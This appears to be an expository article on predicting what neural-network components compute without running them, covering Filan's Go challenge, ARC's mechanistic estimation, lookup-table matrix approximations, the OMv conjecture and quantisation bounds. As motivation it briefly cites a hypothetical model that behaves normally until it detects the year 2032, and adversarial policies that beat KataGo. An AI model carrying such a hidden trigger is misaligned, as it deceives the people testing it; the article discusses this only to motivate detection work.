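# Predicting what the parts of a neural network compute without running them

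## What it means to predict a component instead of running it

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple operations. Training sets the program's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone with the trained weights can then compute the output for any input by carrying out the operations in order. Doing this once for one input is called a forward pass.

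A forward pass gives a network's exact output, which is enough for most purposes, but researchers have also looked for ways to predict what a network, or a single operation inside it, will output without running it. A predictor is any model or procedure that does this, and the network it makes predictions about is its target network. Some predictors are small models that predict which parts of a layer will matter for a given input. Others are language models that are given a file of weights, or formulas that calculate averages for each layer from those of the previous layer. Predictors differ in how much computation they need and how reliable they are.

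### The operations

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a list of inputs by it gives a new list in which every entry is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each sum is the pre-activation of one neuron. The neuron then applies a fixed rule, called an activation function, to that number. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The neurons that receive their sums from the same matrix form a layer, and the layer's outputs are the inputs to the next matrix. A component is a matrix multiplication, an activation function, a neuron or a whole layer.

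With two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, the network is

M(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x))

where the W's are weight matrices. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define their networks this way, with any number of layers and the same number of neurons in each. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the standard name for this plain design.) The networks in chatbots and game programs have further operations, but they too alternate matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions. The nonlinear part matters. Without it the matrices would multiply together into a single matrix, and the whole network would be one weighted sum per output.

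A very small network is enough to illustrate most of what follows. It has two inputs, two neurons and one output:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At x = (2, 1) the pre-activations are 1 and 3. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the output is 2·1 − 3 = −1. At x = (1, 2) the pre-activations are −1 and 3, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is −3.

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point arithmetic operations. The small network takes nine FLOPs (six multiplications and three additions), plus two comparisons for the ReLUs. Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n-by-n matrix takes about 2n² FLOPs. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has five 256-by-256 matrices, so a forward pass takes roughly 655,000 FLOPs.

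### The Go challenge

In *Challenge* (May 2021), Daniel Filan asked readers to learn everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo, which combines a neural network that rates moves and positions with a search that looks ahead. Filan wrote that a reader who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves, without playing the game out. The reader could also write a new program that plays the same way, without copying the numbers in the original's neural network.

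Anyone can download KataGo's weights, and someone who memorised them and the code could in principle work out every move with a pencil and a great deal of time. A commenter on Filan's post argued that this person would still lack the knowledge of Go encoded in the weights, because they could use the numbers only by simulating the program, which only gives them its move.

Another commenter suggested scoring people on how accurately they predict the program's moves, but had trouble setting the rules. The contest would have to ban running a second copy of the program, tracing the code by hand, and memorising the code to trace it in one's head. Eventually it would have to ban every automated aid, because any system that predicts the moves well is in effect a Go program.

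Another objection was that part of the program's skill might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with coefficients that follow no shorter rule. Also, if several teams trained equally strong programs from different random starting points, the programs would choose different moves in many positions, so nobody could derive one program's exact choices from principles of Go. Filan accepted some of this, and said that an inexact description of the program's responses would be enough if it captured the relevant details.

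### The line between predicting and running

That concession suggests a workable test. A procedure predicts a component rather than runs it when it is less accurate but uses less computation, covers more cases or gives a description people can read.

The reader with the pencil fails the test because the answers, though exact, take far more work than a forward pass and come one position at a time. A second network that has learned to reproduce a matrix multiplication perfectly, but needs as much computation as the original, also fails. A copy of the network with coarsely rounded weights barely passes, since it gives up a little accuracy to save memory or time.

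Deleting both ReLUs from the small network reduces its formula to x₁ − 3x₂, which takes two FLOPs. This shorter formula reduces computation but introduces error. At (2, 1) it gives −1, which is correct, but at (1, 2) it gives −5 when the right answer is −3. Another way to predict the output is to use a rule. When x₁ is less than or equal to x₂, the output is never above zero, because the first term is zero and the second can only subtract. This rule covers half of all possible inputs and can be applied without running anything, but it doesn't specify how far below zero the output falls.

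Monte Carlo sampling combines running with predicting, because it runs the network on random inputs and uses their average output to estimate the average over all inputs. It is best treated as the baseline that a predictor of averages has to beat. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, gives an example that separates sampling from what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, which follows from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough argument from its structure gives an average output of 0, and a check of a hundred inputs gives an output of 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero. The mechanistic estimator counts the hundred checked inputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has no structural reason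 to change it.

ARC thinks that if a network always outputs 1, it does so for some reason that a short explanation could capture, and that the estimator should have that explanation before it gives the answer.

### Why anyone would want to

One motive for prediction is to check a network on inputs that nobody has tried. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then might never reveal the problem. Rare failures can also become much more common when conditions change, so their rarity in testing offers only limited reassurance.

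Knowing a network's structure can make it possible to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling. In a hypothetical case from ARC, an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophe directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Finding the structure is the hard part, and real networks won't divide so neatly into independent conditions.

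Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lures KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but human experts can learn the trick and use it themselves. This is the sort of counter-strategy that Filan wanted people to foresee, but it was found by running the network a very large number of times. KataGo's developer trained the program against such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a further variant that still won 56% of games against an updated version that searched 65,536 positions per move.

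People also want to understand what a network does. Chess engines play far beyond human level, and Press and Golubev (2026) begin *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* by saying that people often find the ideas behind the engines' moves hard to grasp. Research on the internals of game-playing networks has leaned towards chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), itself a study of a chess network, cites several lines of research on chess and one narrow study of a Go network.

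ARC doesn't think the account has to be readable. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complex for a person to follow in full, and wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use, possibly as long as the network itself. Filan's reader would learn nothing from reading such an explanation, but a program might use it to answer Filan's questions.

The remaining motive is to save money. ReLU outputs zero when a neuron's pre-activation is negative, so if a predictor can identify those cases with little compute, the computer can skip the weighted sum. A company that runs the same network billions of times may accept small errors in exchange for the savings.

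### Three questions and four sources of knowledge

Predictors answer different questions, and it is easy to credit one with an answer to a question that it never addressed.

The narrowest task is to predict the output on one particular input, such as −3 for the small network at (1, 2). A second is to predict the average output over a distribution of inputs, which for the small network is about 0.56 when both inputs come from a standard normal distribution. Wu and colleagues work on this second task. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a companion post to their paper, they stress that they estimate the average "without running the model even once", though so far the method relies on the weights being random, as they are before training. They also make the much bolder conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any other estimation procedure if it has access to the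 history of how training produced the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

A third question is about a general property of the network. In the small network, for example, doubling both inputs always doubles the output. For a trained image classifier, the property might be its accuracy on new pictures or the settings its developers used in training.

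A predictor that does well on one question may do badly on another. For example, one that returns 0.56 for every input gets the small network's average right but is useless for the input (1, 2).

As for where a predictor gets its knowledge, there are four possibilities:

- **Weights stored in its own parameters.** Training has in effect made the predictor memorise the target network's numbers, or some approximation to them.
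- **Weights supplied as input.** The predictor reads the numbers afresh for each target network, so one predictor can serve many. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, gives the reason for hoping that this works. Together with the network's architecture, the weights fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, review the field that has grown up around treating weights as data.
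- **Examples of inputs and outputs.** The predictor never sees the weights. The attackers in Wang and colleagues had this kind of access. They could evaluate KataGo's network on any position they liked but could not look inside it.
- **A description in words.** Somebody, or some language model, has written down what the component does, and the predictor works from the text.

Descriptions are the most readable source but so far a rather weak one. Press and Golubev tested them on chess. For each of 100 starting positions, they showed a language model four boards that follow from the move the chess engine Stockfish rated best and four that follow from a worse move. The model had to propose motifs, which are features present on the good boards and absent from the bad ones, and write each as a small program. Press and Golubev then tested the motifs on 24 unseen boards, of which eight were good,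 eight were bad, and eight were "nearby negatives", which follow from the best move but lose the advantage later. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies.

Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This matched all the boards the model had seen, but it also matched every nearby negative and scored zero. In a second method, the model built a stock of motifs in advance, keeping those that appeared more often in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 boards. This raised the average to 29.6%.

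The scoring is strict because a motif that can't tell a good board from a very similar one gets nothing. Random answers would average about 35%, because they would get some boards right in each group, so even the better figure is low. The test also checks only whether a motif identifies favourable positions, and a motif could pass without matching anything Stockfish computes internally.

### Measuring a prediction

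The main measure of error for numerical outputs is relative squared error, which is the mean squared error of the predictions divided by the mean squared size of the true outputs. A perfect predictor scores 0. A predictor that always answers zero scores 1, so any score above 1 is worse than always predicting zero. Here is the shortened formula x₁ − 3x₂ compared with the small network on four inputs.

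| Input (x₁, x₂) | True output | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors and the squared true outputs both add up to 14, so the relative squared error is 1. By this measure, the formula is no better than always predicting zero.

By contrast, the predictions look perfect when judged by correlation, which measures how closely predictions and true outputs rise and fall together. On these four inputs the correlation is exactly 1, the maximum. The predictions vary twice as widely as the true outputs, but in perfect step with them. Halving every prediction lowers the relative squared error to 0.07 but leaves the correlation unchanged. With normally distributed inputs the correlation is lower, about 0.86, but in general predictions can correlate highly with the true outputs and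 still be badly off in size, which does damage if the next layer has to use them.

When the output is a choice, such as a move in a game or a yes or no, the natural measure is the rate of agreement, which is the share of cases in which the predictor's output matches the network's. For example, if we only predict whether the output is above zero, the shortened formula agrees with the small network on three of the four inputs. The rate of agreement should also be compared with a baseline, because a predictor that always outputs zero agrees 95% of the time with a neuron that outputs zero 95% of the time.

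To score an estimate of an average, Wu and colleagues divide its squared error by the variance of the network's output across inputs. Monte Carlo sampling with N samples then has an expected error of exactly 1/N, so a method with an error of 0.001 is as accurate as averaging a thousand runs of the network.

We measure computation in FLOPs and memory in bits. The small network's six weights take up 96 bits at 16 bits each, and a predictor that has memorised a network needs memory for whatever information it keeps about the weights.

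## Replacing a known matrix multiplication with a learned approximation

A matrix multiplication is the easiest component of a network to learn from examples. Suppose we have the outputs of a fixed matrix W with n columns for n linearly independent inputs, meaning that none of the inputs is a weighted sum of the others. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the corresponding columns of a matrix Y, then WX = Y. Because the inputs are independent, X has an inverse, so W = YX⁻¹ and the n examples determine every weight exactly.

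Two examples are enough to predict what the first-layer matrix of the small network in the previous section does to any input. The matrix turns (2, 1) into (1, 3) and (1, 2) into (−1, 3). The input (5, 4) is twice (2, 1) plus (1, 2), so its output must be twice (1, 3) plus (−1, 3), which is (1, 9). This method fails once an activation function is applied, because the ReLU of a sum usually differs from the sum of the ReLUs.

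Recovering W doesn't reduce the computation needed to use it, because multiplying by the same matrix still takes about 2n² FLOPs. To save computation, a predictor has to use a pattern in the matrix or in its inputs.

### Low-rank approximation

The classic shortcut replaces an n×n matrix W with a product of two thinner matrices, W ≈ UV. V reduces the n inputs to r numbers, and U expands those into n outputs. When r is below n/2, this takes fewer FLOPs (about 4nr) than multiplying by W directly (about 2n²).

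The best U and V come from the singular value decomposition, which splits W into n separate channels of different strengths. The best rank-r approximation keeps the r strongest channels. If the inputs have no preferred direction, the relative squared error equals the discarded channels' share of the total squared strength.

So the method works well when a few channels dominate, which isn't the case in a large square matrix of independent random weights. For such a matrix, setting r to n/8 cuts the arithmetic fourfold but gives a relative squared error of about 0.62. Setting r to n/2 no longer reduces the arithmetic, and the error is still about 0.11.

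A variant reduces the inputs instead. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the r directions in which a sample of inputs varies most, and drops the rest of each input before multiplying. *Efficient approximations of matrix multiplication using truncated decompositions* (2025) describes a related method that made a language model faster without noticeably harming it, though the speedup was measured against a naive exact multiplication.

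### MADDNESS

Blalock and Guttag (2021), in *Multiplying Matrices Without Multiplying*, took a different route. Their method, MADDNESS, does all its multiplying in advance. It needs W and a sample of typical inputs, and the preparation goes like this:

1. Divide the n inputs into C blocks.
2. For each block, build a decision tree from the sample. The tree makes four comparisons, each between one entry of the block and a threshold, and so sends the block to one of 16 leaves. Training picks the entries and thresholds one level at a time, to make the blocks that land together as similar as possible.
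3. Give each leaf a prototype, which is the average of the sample blocks that landed there. A least-squares fit then adjusts all the prototypes together, so that they reproduce the sample more closely.
4. Multiply every prototype by the matching weights in W, and store the results in tables.

To process a new input, the computer runs each block down its tree, looks up the stored result for the leaf it reaches, and adds the results from the C blocks. This takes 4C comparisons in total, plus C lookups and about C additions for each neuron. Exact multiplication needs n multiplications and nearly as many additions for each neuron. Each tree has 16 leaves because 16 one-byte table entries fit in a single processor register, where the processor can look up many of them at once.

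Here is a version small enough to do by hand, with four inputs, two neurons, two blocks and only one comparison per block. The first neuron has weights (1, −1, 2, 1) and the second has (0, 2, 1, −1). The first block contains x₁ and x₂, and goes to the prototype (1, 4) if x₁ is below 3 and to (6, 2) otherwise. The second block contains x₃ and x₄, and goes to (2, 0) if x₄ is below 2 and to (3, 5) otherwise. The stored products are:

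| Block | Prototype | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 4) | −3 | 8 |
| First | (6, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Second | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Second | (3, 5) | 11 | −2 |

The input (5, 2, 3, 4) goes to the prototypes (6, 2) and (3, 5). The predicted pre-activations are 4 + 11 = 15 and 4 − 2 = 2. The true values are 13 and 3, so the relative squared error is 5/178, or about 0.03.

Blalock and Guttag timed the method on a single thread of a laptop processor. Across hundreds of matrices, it often ran 100 times faster than exact multiplication and ten times faster than the other approximate methods of the time. They also used it to replace the final layer, which takes 512 inputs, in two image classifiers. It ran more than ten times faster than exact multiplication there, with almost identical accuracy. At a setting that ran about 100 times faster than exact multiplication, it compressed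 the 512 inputs from 2,048 bytes to 4, enough to store eight leaf numbers.

MADDNESS had a much larger relative squared error on image filters that detect edges than on those that blur. Blalock and Guttag think this is probably because the outputs of edge filters vary far less than the image does, so even a small absolute error is relatively large. The approach has this weakness with any matrix that cancels most of the input and keeps the small differences, because the prototypes only approximate the input and the matrix keeps their errors too.

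They had not yet sped up a whole network or tried the method on GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Their trees also have no useful gradient, which makes it hard to train a network that contains them.

### Why the inputs have to be familiar

In the worked example, doubling the input to (10, 4, 6, 8) should double the outputs to 26 and 6. But the new input is matched to the same two prototypes as before, so the prediction is still 15 and 2, and the relative squared error rises from 0.03 to 0.19. The error would keep rising with larger inputs, because the tables hold a finite number of answers, all within the range that the training sample produced.

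A low-rank approximation fails when an input points in one of the directions that the approximation leaves out. The approximation is still a linear map, so doubling the input doubles the prediction and doesn't change the relative squared error.

Information theory shows how much the tables depend on familiar inputs. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, so they have no pattern, and a method uses b bits to choose a prototype for each block of d numbers. Its relative squared error in reproducing the inputs is then at least 2^(−2b/d), however good the prototypes are. The same limit applies to the output if W only rotates its input. The 100-fold setting of MADDNESS used four bits for every 64 numbers, so its error on such inputs would be at least 0.92, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

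A learned approximation can do well on real classifiers only because their activations, the numbers passing between layers, are strongly patterned. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the same point about networks in general in *LUT-DLA*. Networks contain many similar features and much redundant data, so a few prototypes can stand in for a large number of inputs. In the final layer of an image classifier, the clusters are presumably closely related to the classes, since the network has learned to separate them.

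Blalock and Guttag proved a bound on the error for new inputs, but it holds only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. The approximation also seems to work on mildly novel inputs. In the filter tests, they trained on images from 50 categories and tested on images from 51 others, and small patches of the new kinds of object evidently look much like patches of the old kinds. Neither the bound nor the tests show how accurate the approximation would be on inputs designed to be strange.

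### Lookup tables in language models

Converting a whole network is harder than converting one layer, because each layer's input contains errors from the layers before it. An early system, LUT-NN, did badly at this. Li and colleagues report that on BERT, an older language model, it averaged 38.6 across six language tests. On one of them, a choice between two answers, it scored 49.3%, about the same as guessing.

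Their own method, which trains the prototypes with the weights frozen and then trains both together, averaged above 84. Language models converted this way lost between 1.4 and 3.0 points of accuracy. Shorter blocks improved accuracy. A small image classifier scored 91.7% originally, 87.8% with blocks of nine numbers and eight prototypes each, and 90.8% with blocks of three numbers and 16 prototypes each.

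*LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) converts all the linear layers of Qwen 3 1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to table lookups. It uses blocks of two numbers with 64 prototypes per block, or six bits per pair, which lowers the error floor for patternless inputs to about 0.016.

With short blocks, the tables would take up more memory than the weights they replace. Two weights take up 4 bytes at 16 bits each, but a table with a one-byte entry for each of the 64 prototypes takes up 64 bytes, 16 times as much. He et al. avoided this by grouping the weights as well. They assigned each pair of weights to one of 16 weight prototypes, so that 512 pairs could share a single table of 64 × 16 products. This takes about 10 bits of storage per weight.

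They compared the result with the original model and with SmoothQuant, an established method that keeps ordinary multiplication but rounds the numbers to 8 bits. Four of their eight tests were:

| Test | Original | SmoothQuant | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 87.6 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| RTE (a smaller test of the same kind) | 80.9 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 72.8 | 71.3 | 69.7 |
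| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 33.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 |

The tables lowered scores by 0.7 to 4.4 points across the eight tests, and SmoothQuant was more accurate on every one. Any advantage of the tables is therefore in speed and energy, and it depends on the hardware. On an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits and plenty of built-in memory, the converted model ran 1.1 to 3.3 times faster than on comparable GPUs. But He et al. estimated that with a 32-billion-parameter model, their system would run at about 0.8 times the speed of a GPU using 4-bit weights.

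These scores measure how well the converted model performs its task, which isn't quite the same as how well the tables predict the outputs of the original components. Both teams changed the weights during conversion, so a layer could produce different outputs than it originally did, as long as later layers adapted.

Some lookup tables compute the multiplication exactly. *SAIL* (2025) stores sums of weights instead of products with prototypes. Three weights have eight possible sums, counting the empty one, and one bit from each of the three inputs determines which sum to fetch. For 4-bit inputs, shifting and adding the results of four lookups gives the weighted sum. Because this method runs the component rather than predicting its output, it works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

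### A conjectured limit on exact answers

Low-rank approximations and learned tables both save work by accepting errors. Computer scientists suspect that no method can, in general, compute Wx both quickly and exactly for every x, even after preprocessing W for a long time and storing whatever is useful.

The question has been studied with a simplified problem. An algorithm receives an n-by-n matrix M of zeros and ones and can take any polynomial amount of time to prepare. Then n vectors of zeros and ones arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must output M times each vector before it receives the next. The products are Boolean: an output entry is 1 if the corresponding row of M and the vector both have a 1 in at least one of the same positions, and 0 otherwise. The direct method takes about n³ steps for all n vectors.

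Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak conjectured in 2015 that no algorithm can do much better. *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026) states their online matrix-vector (OMv) conjecture as the claim that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm with polynomial preprocessing solves the problem in O(n^(3−ε)) total time with an error probability of at most 1/3. If the conjecture is true, polynomial preprocessing cannot reduce the time per vector to n^(2−ε).

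The conjecture applies to ordinary multiplication too. The ordinary product of a row and a vector of zeros and ones counts the positions where both have a 1, and the Boolean answer is 1 whenever that count is above zero. An exact method that beat n² by a power of n for every matrix would therefore refute the conjecture. Smaller savings are possible. According to *Beat n^3 / 2^Ω(√log n) total time for Online Matrix-Vector multiplication*, an entry in a list of open problems, Larsen and Williams still held the record in August 2026 with a 2017 method that improves on n³ total time by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n.

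The hardness of the Boolean problem doesn't carry over to approximate answers, because the Boolean answer can depend on a single shared position. Suppose a row and a vector typically share 250 positions out of 1,000. A predictor that is off by ten has a relative squared error of about 0.002, which is excellent for a neural network. But it can't distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1, and hard cases of the Boolean problem can consist entirely of such choices.

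The conjecture also concerns worst-case matrices and vectors, so it doesn't rule out exact shortcuts for special ones. *Fast and simple multiplication of bounded twin-width matrices* (2026) gives one for matrices whose similar rows and columns can be merged pair by pair with few conflicts. After preprocessing, each matrix-vector product takes close to n steps instead of n².

Random matrices are no easier to multiply by a vector than the hardest ones when the arithmetic is exact and over a finite field (a number system such as the remainders after division by a prime). *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) shows this with a reduction. For any matrix A and vector v, Av can be found by choosing a random matrix X and subtracting Xv from (A + X)v. Both A + X and X look random, so a fast exact method for random matrices would give a fast exact method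 for every matrix. The reduction fails for approximate answers over ordinary numbers, because the errors in the two products don't cancel and can easily be larger than Av.

### What the 2026 results changed

Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes two OpenAI papers. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, and in November it published a proof that no exact method can have a lower exponent. The method takes about n^1.25 operations for each column of the second matrix, far below n², but it needs all the columns at the start. In the online matrix-vector (OMv) problem, the columns arrive one by one, much as a language model can't process its next word until it has chosen the current one. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics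 (2016) point out that refuting the OMv conjecture would take a very different approach from the usual fast algorithms.

Another October result came closer. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm discovered by Claude that refuted two central hypotheses about which problems are hard, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about finding shortest paths. It also refuted three variants of OMv in which an algorithm gets a hint in advance.

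In the simplest variant, M has n rows and t columns, and the hint is a list of n candidate vectors, one of which will be the real vector. An algorithm can multiply all the candidates at once, in about n² steps when t is small, or wait for the real vector and spend about nt steps on it. Under the conjecture, no algorithm could improve on both times by a power of n. When t is n^0.05, the new algorithm takes about n^1.997 steps after the hint and n^1.022 after the vector arrives, compared with n² and n^1.05. A follow-up, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), extended the refutation from values of t below about n^0.12 to values below about n^0.17.

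The original OMv conjecture, which does not involve hints, still stands. In *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems*, Ko (2026) reviewed the year's refutations, including the refutation of a third central hypothesis about logical formulas, and confirmed that they do not affect the original conjecture.

It is less clear how much confidence the conjecture deserves. In *Non-Boolean OMv*, Hu and Polak described it as less studied and less well understood than the more popular hypotheses in the field, and the three most prominent of those have now been disproved. OMv may still stand partly because fewer people have tried to disprove it. The proven limits are also much weaker than the conjectured one. Ko studied a closely related problem in which an algorithm maintains a growing set and must report whether it overlaps with one of N stored sets, which amounts to computing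 one entry of a Boolean product. Ko proved that the average operation needs on the order of (log N / log log N)² memory accesses, or about 20 when N is a million, ignoring constant factors.

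## How much memory it takes to memorise the weights

The online matrix-vector conjecture, which concerns computing time, is unproven. But there is a proven limit based on memory, at least for random matrices. The number of bits a predictor stores about a matrix W sets a lower bound on its prediction error, no matter how much computing it does.

### The bound

Suppose W is an n-by-n matrix of independent weights from a standard normal (or Gaussian) distribution, and the entries of each input x are also independent and standard normal. Before receiving x, the predictor may store any B bits of information about W. After that it has unlimited computing power. Write R for B/n², the number of stored bits per weight. The minimum error follows in four steps:

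1. For any one set of stored bits, the predictor is some function f(x), possibly a very nonlinear one. Let Ŵ be the matrix that best fits f over random inputs, so that f(x) = Ŵx + g(x). The leftover part g is then uncorrelated with every entry of x.
2. The prediction error is (W − Ŵ)x − g(x). Because the two parts are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is the sum of their mean squares, and dropping g can only reduce it. So Ŵ alone predicts at least as well as the whole predictor.
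3. For these inputs, the mean squared size of (W − Ŵ)x is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and Ŵ. Since Ŵ depends only on the stored bits, it is a compressed copy of W, and the problem reduces to compressing W.
4. Treat the N = n² weights as one point in N-dimensional space. Nearly all random matrices lie about √N from the origin. A relative squared error of D means that the copy lies within about √(ND) of the original. A ball of that radius has D^(N/2) times the volume of the large one, so it takes at least D^(−N/2) copies to cover all the likely matrices. But NR bits can distinguish only 2^(NR) copies, so D is at least 2^(−2R).

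The last step is a sketch of a classic result in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about lossy compression. In *Optimal Quantization for Matrix Multiplication*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2024) proved the bound for matrix products of any size and showed that a suitable code comes arbitrarily close to it when n is large.

| Bits per weight | Smallest relative squared error | Memory for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
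|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.1 MB |
| 2 | 6.25% | 4.2 MB |
| 3 | 1.56% | 6.3 MB |
| 4 | 0.39% | 8.4 MB |
| 8 | 0.0015% | 16.8 MB |

Each extra bit per weight divides the squared error by four. By this standard, low-rank approximation is a very wasteful way to store a random matrix. With 16-bit numbers, the rank-n/8 version from the previous section takes as much memory as 4 bits per original weight, but its error was about 62%, when an error of 0.39% is possible with the same memory.

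### How close practical methods come

The usual way to compress weights is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. The crudest version keeps only the sign. If the weights are standard normal, the best guess is then about 0.80 for a positive weight and −0.80 for a negative one, which gives a relative squared error of 36%. The lower bound on the error at one bit per weight is 25%, but reaching it requires compressing many weights jointly.

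At higher precision, a common method applies a random rotation, then spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculate its error as (2/3)·ln n·2^(−2R). For n = 4,096 and 4 bits this is about 2.2%, more than five times the minimum. The levels have to cover weights about four standard deviations from zero, so many of them fall on values that rarely occur.

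Floating-point formats also waste bits. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) estimates that when both the weights and the inputs are compressed, a format with M fraction bits is as accurate as an ideal code with M + 2.23 bits. An 8-bit format with three fraction bits is therefore as accurate as an ideal code of about 5.2 bits.

Most of this waste is avoidable. The computer can round the weights to an evenly spaced grid, then give common values short codes and rare values long ones, as zip compression does. At high precision, this takes only about a quarter of a bit per weight more than the ideal. At 4 bits per weight, the error would be about 0.56%.

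### Why real networks can beat the bound

The derivation assumed that inputs vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't. If half of the directions have variance 16 and the other half have variance 1, using 4 bits for every weight still gives a relative squared error of 0.39%. Giving 5 bits to the weights that act on the high-variance directions and 3 to the rest keeps the average at 4 bits but lowers the error to 0.18%. In general, the lowest achievable error is the error with equal bits multiplied by the ratio of the geometric mean of the variances to their arithmetic mean, provided there are enough bits to give every direction some.

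Using this directly would require storing the list of directions, which takes as many numbers as the matrix itself. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) explains that the directions can instead be used almost entirely during compression. The compressor has data on how the inputs vary, so it can choose roundings whose errors fall mostly in the directions that matter least. The program that reads the weights back doesn't need that data. Finding the best roundings is computationally intractable, so practical methods approximate them.

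The standard approximation, GPTQ, rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) improved on it by using a finer grid for columns whose inputs vary in ways that the other inputs don't predict. The paper proved that at high precision this method needs at most 0.255 bits per weight more than the theoretical minimum, however the inputs are correlated, whereas GPTQ can be arbitrarily far above the minimum. The difference may be small in practice. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found that GPTQ was within about 0.1 bit of WaterSIC when they used activations from the language model Llama-3-8B and a random rotation.

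That analysis no longer holds at around 2 bits, where the two methods differ much more. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on a test of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The original model scores 9.73.

| Method | 2.125 bits | 3.125 bits | 4.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
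| Rounding each weight separately | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 16.30 | 10.30 |
| GPTQ | 57.51 | 12.77 | 10.10 |
| WaterSIC | 11.37 | 10.03 | 9.79 |
| WaterSIC with tuning | 10.18 | 9.73 | 9.67 |

The tuned version appears to beat the original at 4.125 bits, but Lifar and colleagues tuned it on the training portion of the same Wikipedia dataset, so the gain probably comes from training on similar text. The plain version better indicates how well the stored bits preserve the weights, although its score also includes errors that build up from layer to layer. At 1 bit per weight, where the Gaussian floor is 25%, the plain method raised the perplexity of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 9.76 to 82.

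The weights can also have structure that makes them easier to compress. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian is the hardest to compress. If every weight were either 1 or −1, the matrix could be stored exactly with one bit per weight. An untrained network's weights look Gaussian, but they normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the program and its seed, a number a few bytes long, can reproduce them all.

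Training adds less of this structure than one might expect. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy consider trained weights largely similar to independent Gaussian ones, though some models, mostly older ones, have outliers or matrices of reduced rank. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes a bell shape with heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more very large and very small weights. Its method rotates the weights to make them look more Gaussian, which suits standard codes but gives up any memory the unusual shape might have saved.

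More useful irregularities occur in particular places. In the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, some inputs barely vary, so Lifar and colleagues set the corresponding weights to zero and used the bits elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, they found four rows of weights with abnormally large values, which they could delete from the original model with almost no effect on perplexity. A record of these irregularities could also serve as advice to an algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour.

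Storing the weights exactly takes much more memory. Each weight in the Llama-3 models takes up 16 bits, and Lifar and colleagues put its information content at about 10.5 bits. An exact copy of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of such weights would therefore need around 22 MB, compared with 33.6 MB uncompressed.

### Using a neural network as the store

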